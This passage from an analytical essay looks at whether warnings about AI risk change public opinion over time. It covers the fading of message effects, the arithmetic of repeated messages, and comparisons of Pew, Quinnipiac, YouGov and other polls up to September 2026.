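Battiston and his co-authors suggest that the effects of their speeches faded because the speeches worked as reminders. A reminder brings a subject to mind, and its influence ends when people think about something else. New information can change what people believe, and they can use it again whenever the subject comes up. They cite a review in which the economist Stefanie Stantcheva writes that the effects of information last longer than those of reminders.

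This explanation fits the speeches fairly well. The pessimistic speech predicted job losses, but 66% of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so most readers learned little from it. Its largest effect was on how many people mentioned job losses when explaining their views, as one would expect if it acted as a reminder.

However, the researchers did not test a reminder against new information. In the follow-up, they did ask people what the speech had been about, with the option to say they didn't remember seeing one. If the effects had lasted only among people who remembered the speech, that would support the explanation but not prove it, because those people may have cared more about the subject from the start.

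Research on conspiracy theories provides better evidence that the effects of information can last. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers discuss a theory with a chatbot that responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later. The chatbot gave people facts that most of them had probably never heard, at a length few campaign messages can match.

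If the effects of new information do last longer, describing the Hugging Face hack should have a longer effect than a general warning about AI, since most people in the Engagious focus groups hadn't heard of the incident. An extinction headline could be news to some readers and a reminder to others, so its average effect may become smaller and shorter as more people hear about the risk.

### Repetition and replies

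Campaigners can repeat a message before its effect has gone. Suppose a monthly message moves opinion by 3 points each time, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Opinion would be 3 points higher after the first message, 4.2 after the second and 4.7 after the third. It would level off at

3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 points,

and drop back to 2 points just before each new message. Repetition would keep the campaign from losing all its progress, but the gains would stop growing after a few months. A real campaign would probably do worse, because people learn less from a message they have already heard.

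The effects of advertising can fade much faster than this. During the Texas governor's campaign for re-election in 2006, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomly varied when and where his television advertisements ran. The advertisements clearly raised his support at first, but the effect was mostly gone within a couple of weeks.

The timing of an opponent's reply matters too. If a warning raised support for a law by 5 points and a reply on the same day lowered it by 4, support would end up 1 point higher than before the warning. If the same reply came a month later, when only 2 points of the warning's effect were left, support would end up 2 points lower. In Dennis Chong and James Druckman's experiments on other political issues, when people heard opposing arguments weeks apart, the later one usually had more influence. People who had formed a firm opinion on hearing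 the first argument were more likely to stick to it.

This would put campaigners at a disadvantage if they spend their money on a burst of publicity and AI companies respond just before a vote. But an early warning may work better with people who make up their minds immediately. No study has tested either prediction with messages about AI.

### Did concern about losing control collapse?

Years of warnings might change public opinion even if the effect of each one fades. Two claims based on Seismic Foundation data disagree about whether this has happened. According to one, Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, report that it held steady at around 60%.

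Seismic ran its five-country survey once, in June 2025, so at least one of the two figures used to show a two-year fall must come from another survey.

The claim that concern held steady has a similar weakness. Trippenbach and his co-authors base it on Seismic's survey and a 2023 British government survey. Similar figures from different populations don't show that opinion in any one country stayed the same.

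It is also unclear whether Seismic's 60% refers to loss of control. The survey's press release, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), gives 60% as the share of people concerned about AI replacing human relationships and includes no figure for loss of control. Establishing either the collapse or the stability would require asking the same question twice in the same countries.

Combining figures from different pollsters can create a false trend. Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, and 50% in 2025. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), which uses a different measure, reports that concern rose from 30% to 33% over a year. Comparing Pew's first figure with Fathom's second would suggest an 18-point fall, although Pew recorded a one-point fall and Fathom a three-point rise.

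### What happens when pollsters repeat a question

Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide. Pew Research Center (2025) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, though the 2021 wording was slightly different. The 2026 figures come from TechSpot's (2026) report on Pew's latest survey.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
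|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all of the change happened between December 2022 and August 2023. The Center for AI Safety's statement and the open letter calling for a pause both appeared in those months, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. We can't tell from Pew's figures which of these mattered.

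Whatever its cause, the rise in concern has lasted three years, much longer than the effect of a single message in an experiment. The most likely reason is that people kept encountering AI in the news, at work and at school. General concern has stayed flat since 2023, which suggests that later warnings did not raise it further, though it might have fallen without them.

Pew's question about daily life is a poor measure of whether extinction warnings worked. While Pew's figure barely moved, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction nearly tripled between April 2023 and 2026 in small surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory. Americans may have become more aware of the extinction risk without becoming more worried about AI overall.

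Other beliefs have also changed. In Pew's latest survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27%, then rose to 36% and to 47% in 2026. Young adults' views can therefore change a lot while the national average stays steady.

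The strength of people's worry may also have changed. Someone who goes from slightly worried to very worried would give Pew the same answer both times. Rethink Priorities reports that worry about AI had grown since its first polls in 2023, but only marginally between mid-2024 and early 2025. In early 2025, 37% of Americans still worried "only a little bit" and 19% not at all.

### Polls around September 2026

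In September 2026, resignations and warnings at AI companies drew public attention to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced systems called for a slowdown. President Trump opposed one because he feared China would gain an advantage.

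The best available comparison suggests the warnings did little to change Americans' general view of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% of adults said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% said the opposite. Quinnipiac called this "little changed" from its poll in March.

Like Pew's question, this one could miss a growing fear of rogue AI. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but we would need an earlier answer to the same question to tell whether that share had risen. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves, even after weeks of news about such agents.

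Headlines often imply a change in opinion that a single poll can't show. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. The word "now" suggests that most people didn't believe this before, but one set of answers can't establish that.

Comparing polls on the speed of AI development can be misleading. The mid-September figure comes from *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

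| Published | Pollster or report | People asked | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | YouGov | Americans | 71% |
| Mid-September | Gold | Voters | About 50% |
| Early October | AP-NORC | Adults | 64% |
| Early October | YouGov | Registered voters | 71% |

Much of the table's apparent sharp drop in concern over the summer, and of the recovery within weeks of the warnings, probably comes from differences in the polls' questions and samples. AP-NORC, for example, let people answer that the speed was "about right", which 27% did. Even the two October polls, which came out at about the same time, differ by 7 points. The two YouGov figures are the most alike in method, and they show no change.

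Even two polls with the same wording and the same kind of sample could not isolate the effect of the September warnings, because everyone lived through the same month and there was no control group. The warnings also followed the Hugging Face hack and came during an election campaign in which data centres were a prominent issue. If concern had risen by 5 points, a pollster could not have told how much of the rise came from a resignation, an executive's call for a slowdown or a candidate's speech about electricity bills. If concern had stayed the same, the warnings might still have raised it while something else, such as Trump's argument about China, lowered it.

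Chance can also shift poll results. With 1,000 people in each of two polls, the margin of error on the change between them is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects found in experiments.

If news breaks in the middle of a survey, pollsters can measure its effect somewhat better by comparing people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. The two groups should differ little except that the second has heard the news, but this only measures the first reaction. To find out whether a warning's effect lasts, researchers could randomly invite half of a large panel to watch a report about the warning, then ask everyone the same questions a week, a month and six months later. Both halves would live through the same later events, so any remaining difference would come from the report.
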